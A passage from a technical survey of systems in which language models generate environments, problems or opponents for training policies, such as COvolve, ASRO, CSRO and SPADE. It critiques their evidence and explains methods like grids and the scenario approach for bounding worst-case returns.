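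The second domain is navigation on a continuous plane, built with the PyGame library. A disc with a radius of 15 pixels must get entirely inside a rectangular goal zone without passing through rectangular obstacles. The policy receives the position and size of every object. Over the generations, the model turned open arenas into mazes with narrow corridors and dead ends.

The third is the driving simulator CARLA. A car has to complete a loop through a simulated town without hitting anything, running a red light or running out of time. Here the policy sees only part of the scene. It receives the car's motion, the next traffic light, and vehicles and pedestrians up to 35 metres ahead, which is about five seconds of driving at the car's top target speed of 25 km/h. The model made the traffic denser, added pedestrians who stepped into the road more often, and parked cars sticking out into the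 lane. In one scene it placed a red car beside the road to confuse the policy.

A model asked to minimise the score could wall off the goal, so the researchers supplied code to prevent this. In MiniGrid, a breadth-first search checks that the agent can reach the goal, taking keys and doors into account. If a layout fails, the program tries again, up to 1,000 times. In the navigation task, a similar check enlarges every obstacle by the agent's radius and looks for a route on a coarse grid. This check doesn't test whether the agent has enough time to follow the route, although the prompt includes an instruction to raise the step limit as the arena grows.

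The driving task has weaker protection because a search can't easily establish that there is a safe way through moving traffic. COvolve relies on rules instead. The model may not add buses or trucks, and it must keep a safeguard against pedestrians walking into the side of the car. A monitor gets traffic moving again after a jam. The prompt also tells the model to leave at least one feasible driving strategy, but this doesn't guarantee that one exists.

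Sygkounas and colleagues suggest, as future work, rewarding the environment player based on regret. That would change little in the first two domains, where the checks keep the best achievable success rate close to 1. It could matter more in driving, where nobody knows how well the best possible driver would do in a given scene.

The supplied code also shapes the curriculum. For each maze environment, the prompt fixes the grid size and the number of doors, up to six. The navigation prompt suggests larger arenas, longer distances and tighter passages. Some of the growth in difficulty therefore comes from the researchers' templates, and the results don't separate this from the model's contribution.

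### Scores on the growing archive

After each generation, Sygkounas and colleagues tested three ways of using the policies on the archive of all environments generated so far: running only the latest policy, drawing from all policies with equal probability, and using the equilibrium mixture. The latest policy did worse in earlier environments than in the one it was selected for. When this happened, the equilibrium mixture gave some weight to older policies and maintained its performance across the archive as it grew. Whenever the equilibrium put weight on more than one policy, they report, the mixture also had a higher average success rate over the archive than the latest policy.

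As in MIRROR's tests, the baselines are among the mixtures that the equilibrium calculation can return, so apart from sampling noise, neither could have had a better worst case than COvolve. The comparison therefore shows only how much the calculation improved the worst case in these runs.

The average is a fairer test because the linear program doesn't maximise it. But a mixture's average can't exceed that of its best member. In the main run, the final maze policy had the highest average of any maze policy over the whole archive, so apart from noise, the mixture could not have beaten it on that measure at the end.

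Suppose, for example, that the latest policy succeeds 60% of the time in an old environment and 90% in a new one, while an older policy succeeds 100% of the time in the old environment and 20% in the new one. The equilibrium mixture draws the latest policy with probability 0.73 and succeeds 71% of the time in both environments. Compared with the latest policy alone, this raises the worst case by 11 percentage points but lowers the average across the two environments from 75% to 71%.

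The final maze policy's code explains its high average. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to plan over the agent's position and direction, the key it is holding and the doors it has opened, and it replans after every step. Because the policy sees the whole grid, a correct planner should solve every solvable maze given enough steps. A mixture of versions is useful while they have different bugs, but adds little once one version is correct.

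The driving policy is a longer list of special cases. It treats yellow lights as red, waits for pedestrians, and distinguishes cars parked at the kerb from cars stopped in traffic. It passes a parked car only when the opposite lane is clear, and returns to its lane only once it is past the car. Some of these rules handle hazards that the model itself added, such as badly parked cars and sudden bursts of oncoming traffic. A rule for one kind of traffic can easily cause problems in another, so the mixture matters more in driving.

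These results support the claim that keeping old policies and reweighting them protects performance in archived environments when new policies lose abilities. They don't show that a mixture is the best protection, because the latest policy is a weak baseline. A programmer would normally rerun the old tests before accepting a change, but COvolve's selection step doesn't do that.

*Eurekaverse*, an earlier system by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), has a language model write obstacle courses for a simulated four-legged robot and trains the robot by reinforcement learning. In each of five rounds, it trains eight policies on different sets of courses, tests all eight on every course from every round so far, and continues from the one that does best overall. Sygkounas and colleagues compare their mixture with the single policy that has the best average over the archive, but COvolve had already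 selected each of the available policies for its score in just one environment. A more informative baseline would choose among the $K$ new candidates by their results on the whole archive, much as Eurekaverse does.

The evidence also comes from very few runs. Each run produces its own archive, and Sygkounas and colleagues argue that averaging scores across archives would be misleading. They therefore present one run as representative and a second in an appendix. Testing each run's policies on the other run's archive would have avoided the problem, since all the policies would then face the same environments.

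### Removing the curriculum, the code and the stronger model

To test whether the gradual increase in difficulty matters, Sygkounas and colleagues asked the model to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain. The model started from the initial policy, made a limited number of changes, and kept the best version. The resulting policies failed in all three domains, while the mixture from the full loop had some success.

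The comparison shows that the intermediate environments helped this model under these conditions. When a policy fails every episode, all its edited versions may fail too, leaving no difference in score to show which edit to keep. Easier environments can reveal those differences. The result doesn't show that every language model needs a curriculum, because a model free to write a complete planner in one attempt might not need one. Liang and colleagues found a similar benefit for their trained robot, which kept improving on courses adapted to its progress, while robots trained on fixed sets of courses levelled off.

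Sygkounas and colleagues also trained neural networks with standard reinforcement learning in three environments from each of two domains. They used PPO in both domains, QR-DQN for discrete actions, and SAC for continuous actions. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over two training runs.

| Environment number | Mazes, PPO | Mazes, QR-DQN | Navigation, PPO | Navigation, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
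| 0 | 12.0 | 68.5 | 61.7 | 88.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By environment 6, every network failed completely. The networks had a much harder learning problem than the language model because they started with no knowledge of mazes and got a positive reward only for reaching the goal. The language model could already write search algorithms such as A*, and its prompt described what keys and doors do. PPO's 12% in the simplest mazes also suggests that better tuning or longer training would have helped. The test is good evidence that prior knowledge of programming helps in these tasks, but it provides no evidence about the equilibrium mixture because none of the networks took part in the game.

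The last of these tests, a single run, replaced the stronger model with GPT-4.1 and kept the same prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote simpler environments and weaker policies, but the mixture still did better than the latest policy in all three domains. The mixture's advantage in the worst case was again to be expected.

### Unseen mazes and a second town

The archive tests use environments that helped to select the policies, so Sygkounas and colleagues also ran the three strategies in standard environments that COvolve had not generated. They used three MiniGrid benchmarks and Town02 in CARLA. They had developed all the driving policies in Town01, and Town02 has sharper turns, narrower lanes and more intersections than Town01. The navigation task had no standard benchmark. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over two runs of COvolve, with 100 episodes per run.

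| Test | Latest policy | Uniform mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six connected rooms | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| One key and one door, 16 by 16 grid | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.24 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Locked room | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Town02 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

The latest policy alone got perfect scores in the benchmark mazes, so they can't show any benefit from the equilibrium mixture. Sygkounas and colleagues say that the benchmark mazes, which have at most one key and one locked door, are much simpler than the ones COvolve generated. They take the perfect scores as a sign that the policies did not merely fit the evolved mazes. That is a reasonable conclusion, especially for a policy that plans with A*, but success in easier mazes is weak evidence of robustness to harder ones. The paper also includes a picture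 of a harder benchmark, ObstructedMaze-Full, but its table has no result for it.

Town02 is the only test that separates the mixture from the latest policy. The mixture leads there by 0.09, which is as large as the standard deviation of the latest policy's score across the two runs. Two runs are too few to tell whether the equilibrium weights caused the lead. Even if they did, the linear program doesn't guarantee such a lead, because it chose the weights for the worst case in Town01, not for the average score in another town.

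The uniform mixture did worst in every row, most clearly in driving. It gives the crude programs from the first generations the same weight as the last ones, so it often selects a driving policy that can't complete the route. A designer who keeps old policies therefore has to choose their weights carefully, but the weights may not have to come from an equilibrium, since a uniform mixture of only the best few policies might also have done well.

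None of these tests measures how well the mixture performs in the worst environment the model could write next. COvolve produces some evidence about this in every generation, because it scores the current mixture in the new environment before any policy has adapted to it. If those scores rose across generations with the same search effort, the mixture would be getting harder to defeat. Sygkounas and colleagues instead report scores taken after COvolve adds the new policy to the list. These measure how well COvolve repairs failures it has already found, rather than how well the mixture handles new environments.

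## Other systems in which language models generate the tests

COvolve computes an equilibrium mixture, but it selects each new policy in a single environment. Two other systems from 2026 look for replies to the opponent's whole mixture. Several more use a language model to make the tests harder as one agent improves, without solving a game. Their papers also report large gains, so it is unclear how much the equilibrium adds beyond the effect of harder tests.

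### A solver against a generator of hard problems

In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) present Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO), a method that sets a program that solves combinatorial problems against a program that generates them. They tested it on packing items into bins as the items arrive, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and routing delivery vehicles with limited capacity. The language model writes only the part of the solver that makes the choices, such as a function that scores each bin for the next item, and fixed code does the rest. The generator serves as the environment and produces a different problem for each random seed.

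The generator's payoff is the solver's average gap,

$$\text{gap}(s,x)=\frac{V(s,x)-v^*(x)}{v^*(x)},$$

where $V(s,x)$ is the cost of solver $s$'s solution to problem $x$, and $v^*(x)$ is a reference cost. If the reference is the true optimum, the gap is regret as a fraction of the lowest possible cost, so the generator gains nothing from a problem that is expensive for every solver. An exact program supplies the optimum for the tours. For vehicle routing, the reference is the best solution that a strong heuristic finds in a fixed time, so the gap may be too low. For bin packing, ASRO uses a lower bound on the number of bins when it can't certify the optimum. A generator can then raise its payoff with problems where that bound is loose, even if the solver packs them perfectly.

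ASRO runs eight passes of the PSRO loop, with an equilibrium mixture on each side. To find a reply, it keeps a population of 10 or 20 programs and has the model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite them. It prompts the model sometimes for an idea unlike any of the parent programs and sometimes for new constants or simpler code. ASRO scores every version against the opponent's mixture and adds the best one to the list. In one bin-packing run, a generator learned to send items that fit well at first but left gaps too small for later items. The next solver used slightly worse fits early on to keep usable space.

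Each entry in the payoff matrix averages only two, three or five problems, depending on the task, compared with 100 episodes in COvolve. A search for a bin-packing solver can produce 400 candidates (four rounds of 20 programs with five kinds of edit), so the highest score may be partly due to luck. All solvers face the same problems, which makes comparisons between them fairer, but the computed mixture could still be far from an equilibrium.

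The main baseline, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), uses the same search but trains only on problems from one fixed generator. The table shows average gaps in per cent, so lower is better.

| Test problems | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, same distribution as EoH's training | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Bin packing, Hard28 set, smallest items first | 40.02 | 12.45 |
| Tours of 100 random cities | 0.27 | 0.05 |
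| Tours from the TSPLIB library, over 1,000 cities | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Vehicle routing, set A | 20.19 | 16.85 |
| Vehicle routing, set M | 54.22 | 22.45 |

On the Hard28 problems, EoH did exactly as well as two textbook packing rules, while ASRO cut the gap by more than two thirds. These tests are more convincing than COvolve's archive tests because other researchers built the benchmarks for other purposes. But they measure averages, and nobody searched for new problems that would defeat the finished solvers. Some of ASRO's lead came from extra computing. When both methods had 2,200 seconds, its lead on the largest tours shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.2.

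Ke and colleagues attribute their problem-by-problem tour results to "the final ASRO solver", which suggests that they tested one program instead of drawing from the mixture. If so, the mixture helped choose the training problems but was not used in the tests.

*ACEvo* (2025), an earlier system, also has a language model write both solvers and hard problems. It measures difficulty by a similar gap but, according to Ke and colleagues, keeps no list of past programs, which makes cycling more likely. *MOSAIC* (2026) instead evolves problems using the ratio of two heuristics' scores. The ratio is 1 when a problem is equally hard for both, so the search favours problems that separate them, much as PAIRED's generator favours mazes that separate its two policies.

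### Programs that play against programs

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), the opponents are other players. The method, CSRO, keeps one list of game-playing programs and computes an equilibrium mixture of them. It then gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of the game and the opponents' code, or a description of it, and asks for a program that beats the mixture. Hennes and colleagues ran 20 passes with three kinds of oracle. The simplest accepts the model's first attempt. The second returns a losing program to the model with its score, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system that develops several groups of programs in parallel.

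For evaluation, the final mixtures played 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against a near-equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever it can. The baseline was PSRO with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Oracle | Average winnings | Loss to the toughest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Repeated attempts | 43.8 | 9.8 |
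| One attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |

Stronger searches produced mixtures that won more on average and lost less to the toughest opponent. The same should apply to a search for environments.

Hennes and colleagues also played 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions. The mixture lost 67 points to its toughest opponent when the model wrote its programs in one attempt from descriptions of the opponents, and 614 when the prompt left out the opponents. This supports COvolve's practice of showing the environment writer the policies' code. But long code can also hinder the model. Descriptions worked better than code when the model had a single attempt, though code worked better with repeated attempts.

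Showing the model the top five opponents, rather than only those the equilibrium required, also generally gave better results. The equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, and a prompt containing only that program risked producing a narrow reply. An environment writer could likewise see several older policies, even those with little or no weight, so that it doesn't design a maze around one policy's quirks.

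CSRO's rule for when to try again needs a small change for environment games. In a symmetric zero-sum game the value is zero, so a program with a negative score is not a best response. The value of an environment game is usually unknown, but the restricted game's value $v$ can replace zero in the rule. Some listed policy always earns at least $v$ against the environment mixture, so a new policy that earns less needs revision. Likewise, a new environment in which the policy mixture earns more than $v$ is easier than the worst one already listed.

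Two differences between players and environments limit the comparison. The best rock-paper-scissors programs adapt to their opponent during the match, which a fixed maze can't do. A player can't make the game unwinnable, so CSRO needs neither a solvability check nor an estimate of the best achievable return.

### Paying a designer for the value of a hint

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use the difference that a hint makes to estimate regret. One language model plays both roles in their system. As the designer, it writes an environment as a Python program, such as a deduction game or a simulated database with tools for changing records. It also writes a short hint, which may give the key idea or a plan but not the exact answer. As the agent, it attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it for each regret estimate. If $\bar r(e\mid h)$ and $\bar r(e)$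 are the average returns with and without hint $h$, the estimate is

$$\hat r_{\text{regret}}(e)=\bar r(e\mid h)-\bar r(e).$$

The agent with the hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist, so there is no second policy to train. The designer gets little reward for an environment that the agent already solves without the hint, or for one that it fails even with the hint. In one generated task, the hint raised the agent's average return from 0 to 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65.

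The estimate is wrong if the hint is poor. If some policy could always solve the second task, the true regret on that task is 0.70, twice the estimate. A misleading hint can make the estimate negative. This happened for long stretches with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues trained. The average estimate stayed positive with their largest model, which had 30 billion parameters.

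The training reward gives regret a weight of 0.4, after setting negative values to zero and rescaling. The other 0.6 depends on how often the agent wins without the hint. This part is highest for win rates between 40 and 60% and falls on either side. Suppose it falls linearly to zero at a win rate of zero, and regret needs no rescaling. An environment where the hint raises the win rate from 5 to 95% then gives the designer a reward of 0.435, while one where it raises the rate from 50 to 70% gives 0.68. The first would score higher on regret alone. The agent learns more easily from a task it sometimes solves, but this reward no longer makes the designer search for the worst case.

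Each prompt to the designer also includes a document from a large collection of web pages, textbooks or code, and a memory supplies earlier high-regret environments for the designer to vary. Unlike COvolve with its archive, the system doesn't compute a payoff matrix or a mixture from this memory. Each update changes one shared model, and the operator runs a single version of it.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning.

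| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| 400 hand-built environments with adaptive difficulty | 53.0 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE with a different designer reward | 55.9 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

Removing either the memory or the documents lowered the score to about that of a fixed set from a stronger model, so training the designer alone wasn't enough. Without the documents, the designer at one stage wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The alternative reward, which measured how far the agent's success departed from its recent average, kept about 70% of the gain. It lacks both the hint and the preferred range of win rates, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The SPADE variants' scores are somewhat optimistic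 because they come from the best checkpoint on these same benchmarks.

### What the theorem about hints assumes

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler game in which the designer's payoff is regret alone. The designer picks a probability distribution $D$ over a finite set of environments, and the agent picks one policy $\pi$ from a finite set. Let $R_\pi(e)$ be the agent's expected return without the hint, $R_\pi^h(e)$ its return with the hint, and $R^*(e)$ the highest return that any policy in the set achieves without one. The two payoffs are

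$$u_D=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\,[R_\pi^h(e)-R_\pi(e)],\qquad u_A=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\,[R_\pi(e)].$$

The theorem covers pure equilibria, in which the agent runs a single policy instead of drawing from a mixture. At any such equilibrium, the agent is optimal in every valid environment, including those that the designer never chooses, and the hints make no difference. The proof needs three assumptions:

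1. The designer proposes only valid environments.
2. The hint raises every policy's return to exactly $R^*(e)$.
3. For every policy, some other policy gets the same returns without hints as the first gets with them, in all environments at once.

The second and third assumptions together imply that one policy, $\pi^*$, is optimal in every environment. The agent could always switch to $\pi^*$, so at an equilibrium its policy must already be optimal in the environments that the designer chooses, and the designer's payoff is zero. The agent must also have zero regret in every other environment, because otherwise the designer could gain by choosing one where the regret is positive.

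The robot that must pick one of three corridors without seeing the obstacle violates the third assumption. A hint that gives the obstacle's position raises its success rate from 2/3 to 1, but no single policy can match that without the hint. If the designer places the obstacle at random and the robot chooses at random, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Its regret is 1/3, and the robot's policy isn't optimal for any obstacle position.

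A designer can inflate the regret estimate by leaving out something the agent needs and putting it in the hint, even though the agent may have nothing to learn. The theorem rules out this tactic by treating the hint for each environment as fixed, but in training the model writes the hint. In the main games runs, the model is also instructed to include hidden information that the agent must uncover through its actions. A hint that reveals some of this information may save the agent moves that no policy could save without the hint.

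The second assumption is also strong, because it requires even the worst policy to perform perfectly once it has the hint. The task with a hinted return of 0.65 would contradict that assumption if a perfect solution exists.

If one policy is optimal in every environment, it also has the best worst-case return, so the designer doesn't need a mixture. The theorem therefore excludes the cases in which the linear program helps, such as Jestel and colleagues' maze and tile specialists. The theorem is closer to the result for the simulated mouse that could see its whole maze. Liu and colleagues also say they haven't proved their curriculum optimal.

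### Harder tests without a game

In *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026), a coding agent builds 3D scenes in Unreal Engine 5 for a second agent, based on a language model, to navigate. Path length and obstacle density define eight difficulty levels. When the navigating agent's success rate on a batch passes the threshold for its level, the next batch is harder. The navigating agent improves by writing rules based on its failures, such as turning around first when the goal is behind it, and adding them to its instructions.

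This agent succeeded 90% of the time on a separate navigation benchmark, compared with 72% for an agent trained only at level 3 and 50% for one with no training. The 18-point gain over fixed difficulty combines the effects of using harder scenes and introducing them at the right time. Varied scenes helped even without this feedback. Raising the number of different environments from 1 to 30, while keeping the total at 200 training episodes, increased a larger model's success rate by 5.5 points.

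The benchmark was much easier than some of the platform's own tasks. In a separate test on new generated scenes, where agents had to reach a given point, the same 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.4% of the time before training and 7.4% after. A 90% success rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in the worst scene the coding agent could build.

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, go further and make tasks harder without looking at the trained agent's failures. Their agents work through a computer's command line. The argument is that failures show only the weaknesses that an agent meets in its current tasks, and that they become rare as it improves. They instead estimate how unusual a solution is in general:

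$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[-\log p(\sigma_{t-1})-\log p(\kappa_t\mid\sigma_{t-1})\big].$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, $\sigma_{t-1}$ the situation before step $t$, and $\kappa_t$ the skill that the step requires. All the probabilities are for tasks of the same kind. A task becomes harder if its solution has more steps, leads through rarer situations, or needs skills that people rarely use in those situations. A group of language-model agents edits a task in one of these ways and then checks that a reference solution still passes and that doing nothing fails.

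Starting from 500 tasks, the system builds chains of up to 15 successively harder versions. With the two stronger editing settings, success rates eventually fell to zero for all three models Fan and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A reference solution passes every accepted task, so the best achievable success rate is 1, and the models' regret on these last versions is therefore 1.

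A regret-maximising adversary would start with such tasks, but an agent can't learn from tasks it fails on every attempt. The training schedule therefore starts with the earliest versions and moves on only when the agent succeeds in more than six of eight attempts. The agent's results affect when it trains on each task, but not how the tasks are written. Training improved two models by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Fan and colleagues also report that this worked better than training on tasks built around the agent's own failures.

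### The mixture or the harder data

The systems differ most in whether they compute a mixture and in how they produce a new test.

| System | The two sides | Equilibrium mixture | How a new test or opponent arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| COvolve | Policy programs and environment programs | Of policies | Best of several rewrites against the policy mixture |
| ASRO, by Ke and colleagues | Solvers and problem generators | On both sides | Evolutionary search against the solver mixture |
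| CSRO, by Hennes and colleagues | Game-playing programs from one list | Of programs | Code written to beat the mixture |
| SPADE, by Liu and colleagues | One model as designer and agent | None | Reinforcement learning with regret and a preferred win rate |
| *SIMWORLD STUDIO* | A coding agent and a navigating agent | None | A harder level once the agent passes a threshold |
| Environment evolution, by Fan and colleagues | A group of editing agents and a terminal agent | None | Edits that make the solution longer or more unusual |

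None of these papers separates the benefit of the equilibrium mixture from the benefit of harder or more varied data. Ke and colleagues come closest. They test two controls on tour planning, both using the same program search as ASRO. In the self-play control, each side replies only to the other's latest program. The varied-data control has no adversary and draws cities from five fixed patterns, including clusters, grids and rings. The figures are average gaps in per cent.

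| Training | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 | 100 random cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 0.27 |
| Self-play | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| Varied data | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 3.66 | 0.28 |
| ASRO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.82 | 0.06 |

In the four groups of TSPLIB problems, the better control achieved 87, 70, 82 and 51% of ASRO's improvement over EoH, so most of the gain in the first three groups is available without a mixture. ASRO's remaining lead is also uncertain. It beats varied data by 0.30 points on tours of 501 to 1,000 cities, but its own gap on those tours differed by the same amount between the main results (1.43%) and this comparison (1.73%).

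Even if the lead is real, we can't tell from the self-play control whether the equilibrium caused it, because that control removes both the old programs and the mixture. Equal weights on all the stored generators might have worked just as well. ASRO also always gives the original fixed generator at least 30 or 40% of the weight, depending on the task, so its solvers don't train on the pure equilibrium mixture. Ke and colleagues found that a much smaller share could make training unstable, as solvers overfitted to the generated problems.

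A cleaner experiment would keep ASRO's lists and search budget the same and change only the weights on the generators, comparing equilibrium weights, equal weights, and all the weight on the newest generator. It would then test both a single solver and a mixture on new problems, since a mixture can help to choose training data without being the best thing to run. COvolve's comparison with a uniform mixture tests only which mixture is better to run, because it reweights policies after they have been written.

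Which training weights work better may depend on the rest of the method. In Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel results, training against the equilibrium mixture did better than using equal weights in ordinary PSRO, but worse when a diversity bonus was added. Whichever weights are best for training, the linear program is still useful for deciding which mixture to run.

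## Checking whether the environment set contains the real worst case

The linear program finds the best mixture for the listed environments, but the robot will meet others. For a fixed mixture $p$, let $w(S)$ be its lowest expected return in any environment of the set $S$. If $E$ is the list and $\Theta$ is everything the generator can produce, then

$$w(E)\ \ge\ w(\Theta),$$

because $\Theta$ contains every listed environment, so the worst listed return can overstate the true worst case but never understate it. No calculation on the payoff matrix can measure the difference, since the matrix has no column for an environment that nobody has generated. On the third pass of the three-by-three example, the worst listed return was 0.633, while an unlisted environment held the mixture to 0.4.

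### Three sources of error

Missing environments within $\Theta$ are only one reason why a robot may do worse than its worst listed score. Let $\Omega$ contain every setting the robot could meet, as the simulator would run it, and let $w_{\text{real}}$ be the mixture's lowest return in the real settings. The total error then has three parts:

$$w(E)-w_{\text{real}}=\underbrace{w(E)-w(\Theta)}_{\text{search}}+\underbrace{w(\Theta)-w(\Omega)}_{\text{generator}}+\underbrace{w(\Omega)-w_{\text{real}}}_{\text{simulator}} .$$

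Search error comes from environments that the generator can produce but the search did not find. Generator error comes from environments that the simulator could run but the generator can't produce. For example, COvolve's rules forbid buses and trucks, so its driving archive contains no failures involving them. Simulator error arises when the same setting plays out differently in the real world than in the simulator, as it would if real poachers remember patrols for longer than the simulated poachers in MIRROR do.

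Search error can't be negative, and neither can generator error if everything the generator produces could really occur. Simulator error can have either sign. A longer search reduces only search error. A wider generator reduces generator error, but it gives the search more to cover, so search error may grow.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues bound how much worse a policy trained against the worst simulator in a set performs in the real system than the best policy for that system. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows as $\sqrt{\delta H}$, where $\delta$ measures the complexity of the set of simulators and $H$ is the length of the task. They also prove that no method can do much better as $H$ grows. The theorem requires the set to include the real system, but widening the set to ensure this raises $\delta$ and so weakens the guarantee.

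### Searches with and without a guarantee

Suppose a search always finds an environment where the mixture's return is within $e$ of its worst return over $\Theta$. If the mixture earns 0.50 there, its worst return lies between $0.50-e$ and 0.50. McMahan and colleagues had $e=0$ because their camera oracle tried every placement. That was feasible with a few hundred placements, but it would not be with the billion layouts of a building with thirty doors.

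Reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and language models come with no such $e$, so when they find nothing worse than 0.50, the true worst case could still be far below it. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of PSRO by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), similarly notes that an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on regret, meaning what a player could gain by deviating. If a search with the given resources finds no better reply for either player, the pair of mixtures is a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, a term used by Frans Oliehoek and colleagues in 2019.

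Repeating the search makes that statement more precise. If 20 independent runs all fail to find an environment below 0.50, the designer can be 95% confident that a single run has less than a 14% chance of finding one. This bound applies only to the search that was run, so such environments may still exist. A search that never builds a wall longer than five cells will miss every failure that requires a longer wall, however often the designer repeats it.

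Even an imperfect search can find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched head to head differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. Each program was tested with only one such training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

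### Covering the parameters with a grid

A different kind of guarantee is possible if small changes to an environment cause only small changes in return. Suppose that the mixture's return changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two environments, where distance means the largest change in any one parameter. If every allowed environment is within $r$ of a tested one, then

$$w(\Theta)\ \ge\ w(\text{grid})-L\,r .$$

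With six parameters between 0 and 1 and $r=0.05$, each parameter needs ten values (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), so the grid has $10^6$ environments. At 100 episodes each, the test takes 100 million episodes. If $L=1$, the grid's worst return overstates the true worst return by at most 0.05, apart from sampling error. If $L=2$, the same guarantee needs twenty values per parameter, or 64 million environments.

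The possible error also depends on how distance is defined. If the designer knows only a limit on change per unit of straight-line distance, the possible error more than doubles, because the corner of a grid cell is $0.05\sqrt6$, or about 0.12, from the nearest tested point.

An uneven grid can require far fewer tests than an even one. Suppose that $L=1$, the lowest return so far is 0.50 and the designer accepts an error of 0.05. If the return in one environment is 0.80, the designer can skip every environment within 0.35 of it, because the return there can't fall below 0.45. Only the areas where the mixture does badly need closely spaced tests. An uneven grid saves few tests if the mixture gets about the same return everywhere, and the linear program tends to equalize returns across the hard environments.

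The larger problem is finding $L$. No finite $L$ covers a jump in the return, such as the one where a gap becomes narrower than the robot. The designer can treat the two sides of a known jump separately, but may not know where all the jumps are. Estimating $L$ from the steepest change between tested environments can underestimate it, because the return may change more steeply between environments that nobody tested. For environments written as programs, like COvolve's, it is hard even to define a useful distance.

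### Drawing environments at random

The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, needs neither a grid nor a value of $L$. The designer draws environments at random, optimises for the worst of them and gets a limit on how often a new draw will turn out worse still. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the result for problems that are convex in $d$ design variables. Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable probability that a new draw violates the solution, and let $\beta$ be the acceptable risk that the guarantee itself is wrong. It is enough to draw

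$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big)$$

environments. The linear program for a mixture qualifies because its constraints are linear in the weights and the level $v$. Five fixed policies have four free weights, since the fifth follows from the others, and the level makes $d=5$. A violation means a return below the computed level. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, the formula gives $40\times(4.605+5)=384.2$, so the designer needs 385 draws.

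This formula is a simplification. The original proof, by Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, gives the condition

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\ \le\ \beta,$$

and 229 draws satisfy it. No general improvement is possible, because for some problems the left side is exactly the probability that the guarantee fails.

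Higher confidence requires relatively few extra draws, because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm. At a violation rate of 5%, cutting the risk of a wrong guarantee from one in a hundred to one in ten billion raises the number of draws the simple formula requires from 385 to 1,122. Lowering the violation rate requires many more draws. At 0.1%, with the risk still at one in a hundred, the formula requires 19,211.

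If the designer has already fixed the mixture's weights, only the return level is unknown, so $d=1$. Then at most 5% of environments give a return below the lowest one in 90 fresh random environments, again with 99% confidence. This holds however the designer obtained the mixture.

These figures assume exact returns. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the method to environments known only from sample runs. They train a policy on one set of random environments and certify it on a separate set. Using 300 verification environments for a simulated drone, they guaranteed with 99% confidence a 71.0% chance of reaching the target safely in all but 2.7% of environments. With exact returns, 300 environments would have lowered that 2.7% to 1.5%.

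The drone fell short in about 0.3% of environments. Across the six benchmarks, the true violation rates were between 0.2% and 0.5%, so the bounds held but were several times too high. A designer can also discard the worst few verification environments to certify a higher level at a higher risk. With ten of the 300 discarded, the drone's bound rose to 7.5% and its measured violation rate to 5.7%.

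Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, show how to certify a property that the designer didn't optimise for, such as a stricter time limit, using the same draws instead of new test data. The bound depends on the number of draws that determine the solution plus the number that miss the stricter requirement. Repeating this for several levels of return bounds the whole distribution of returns.

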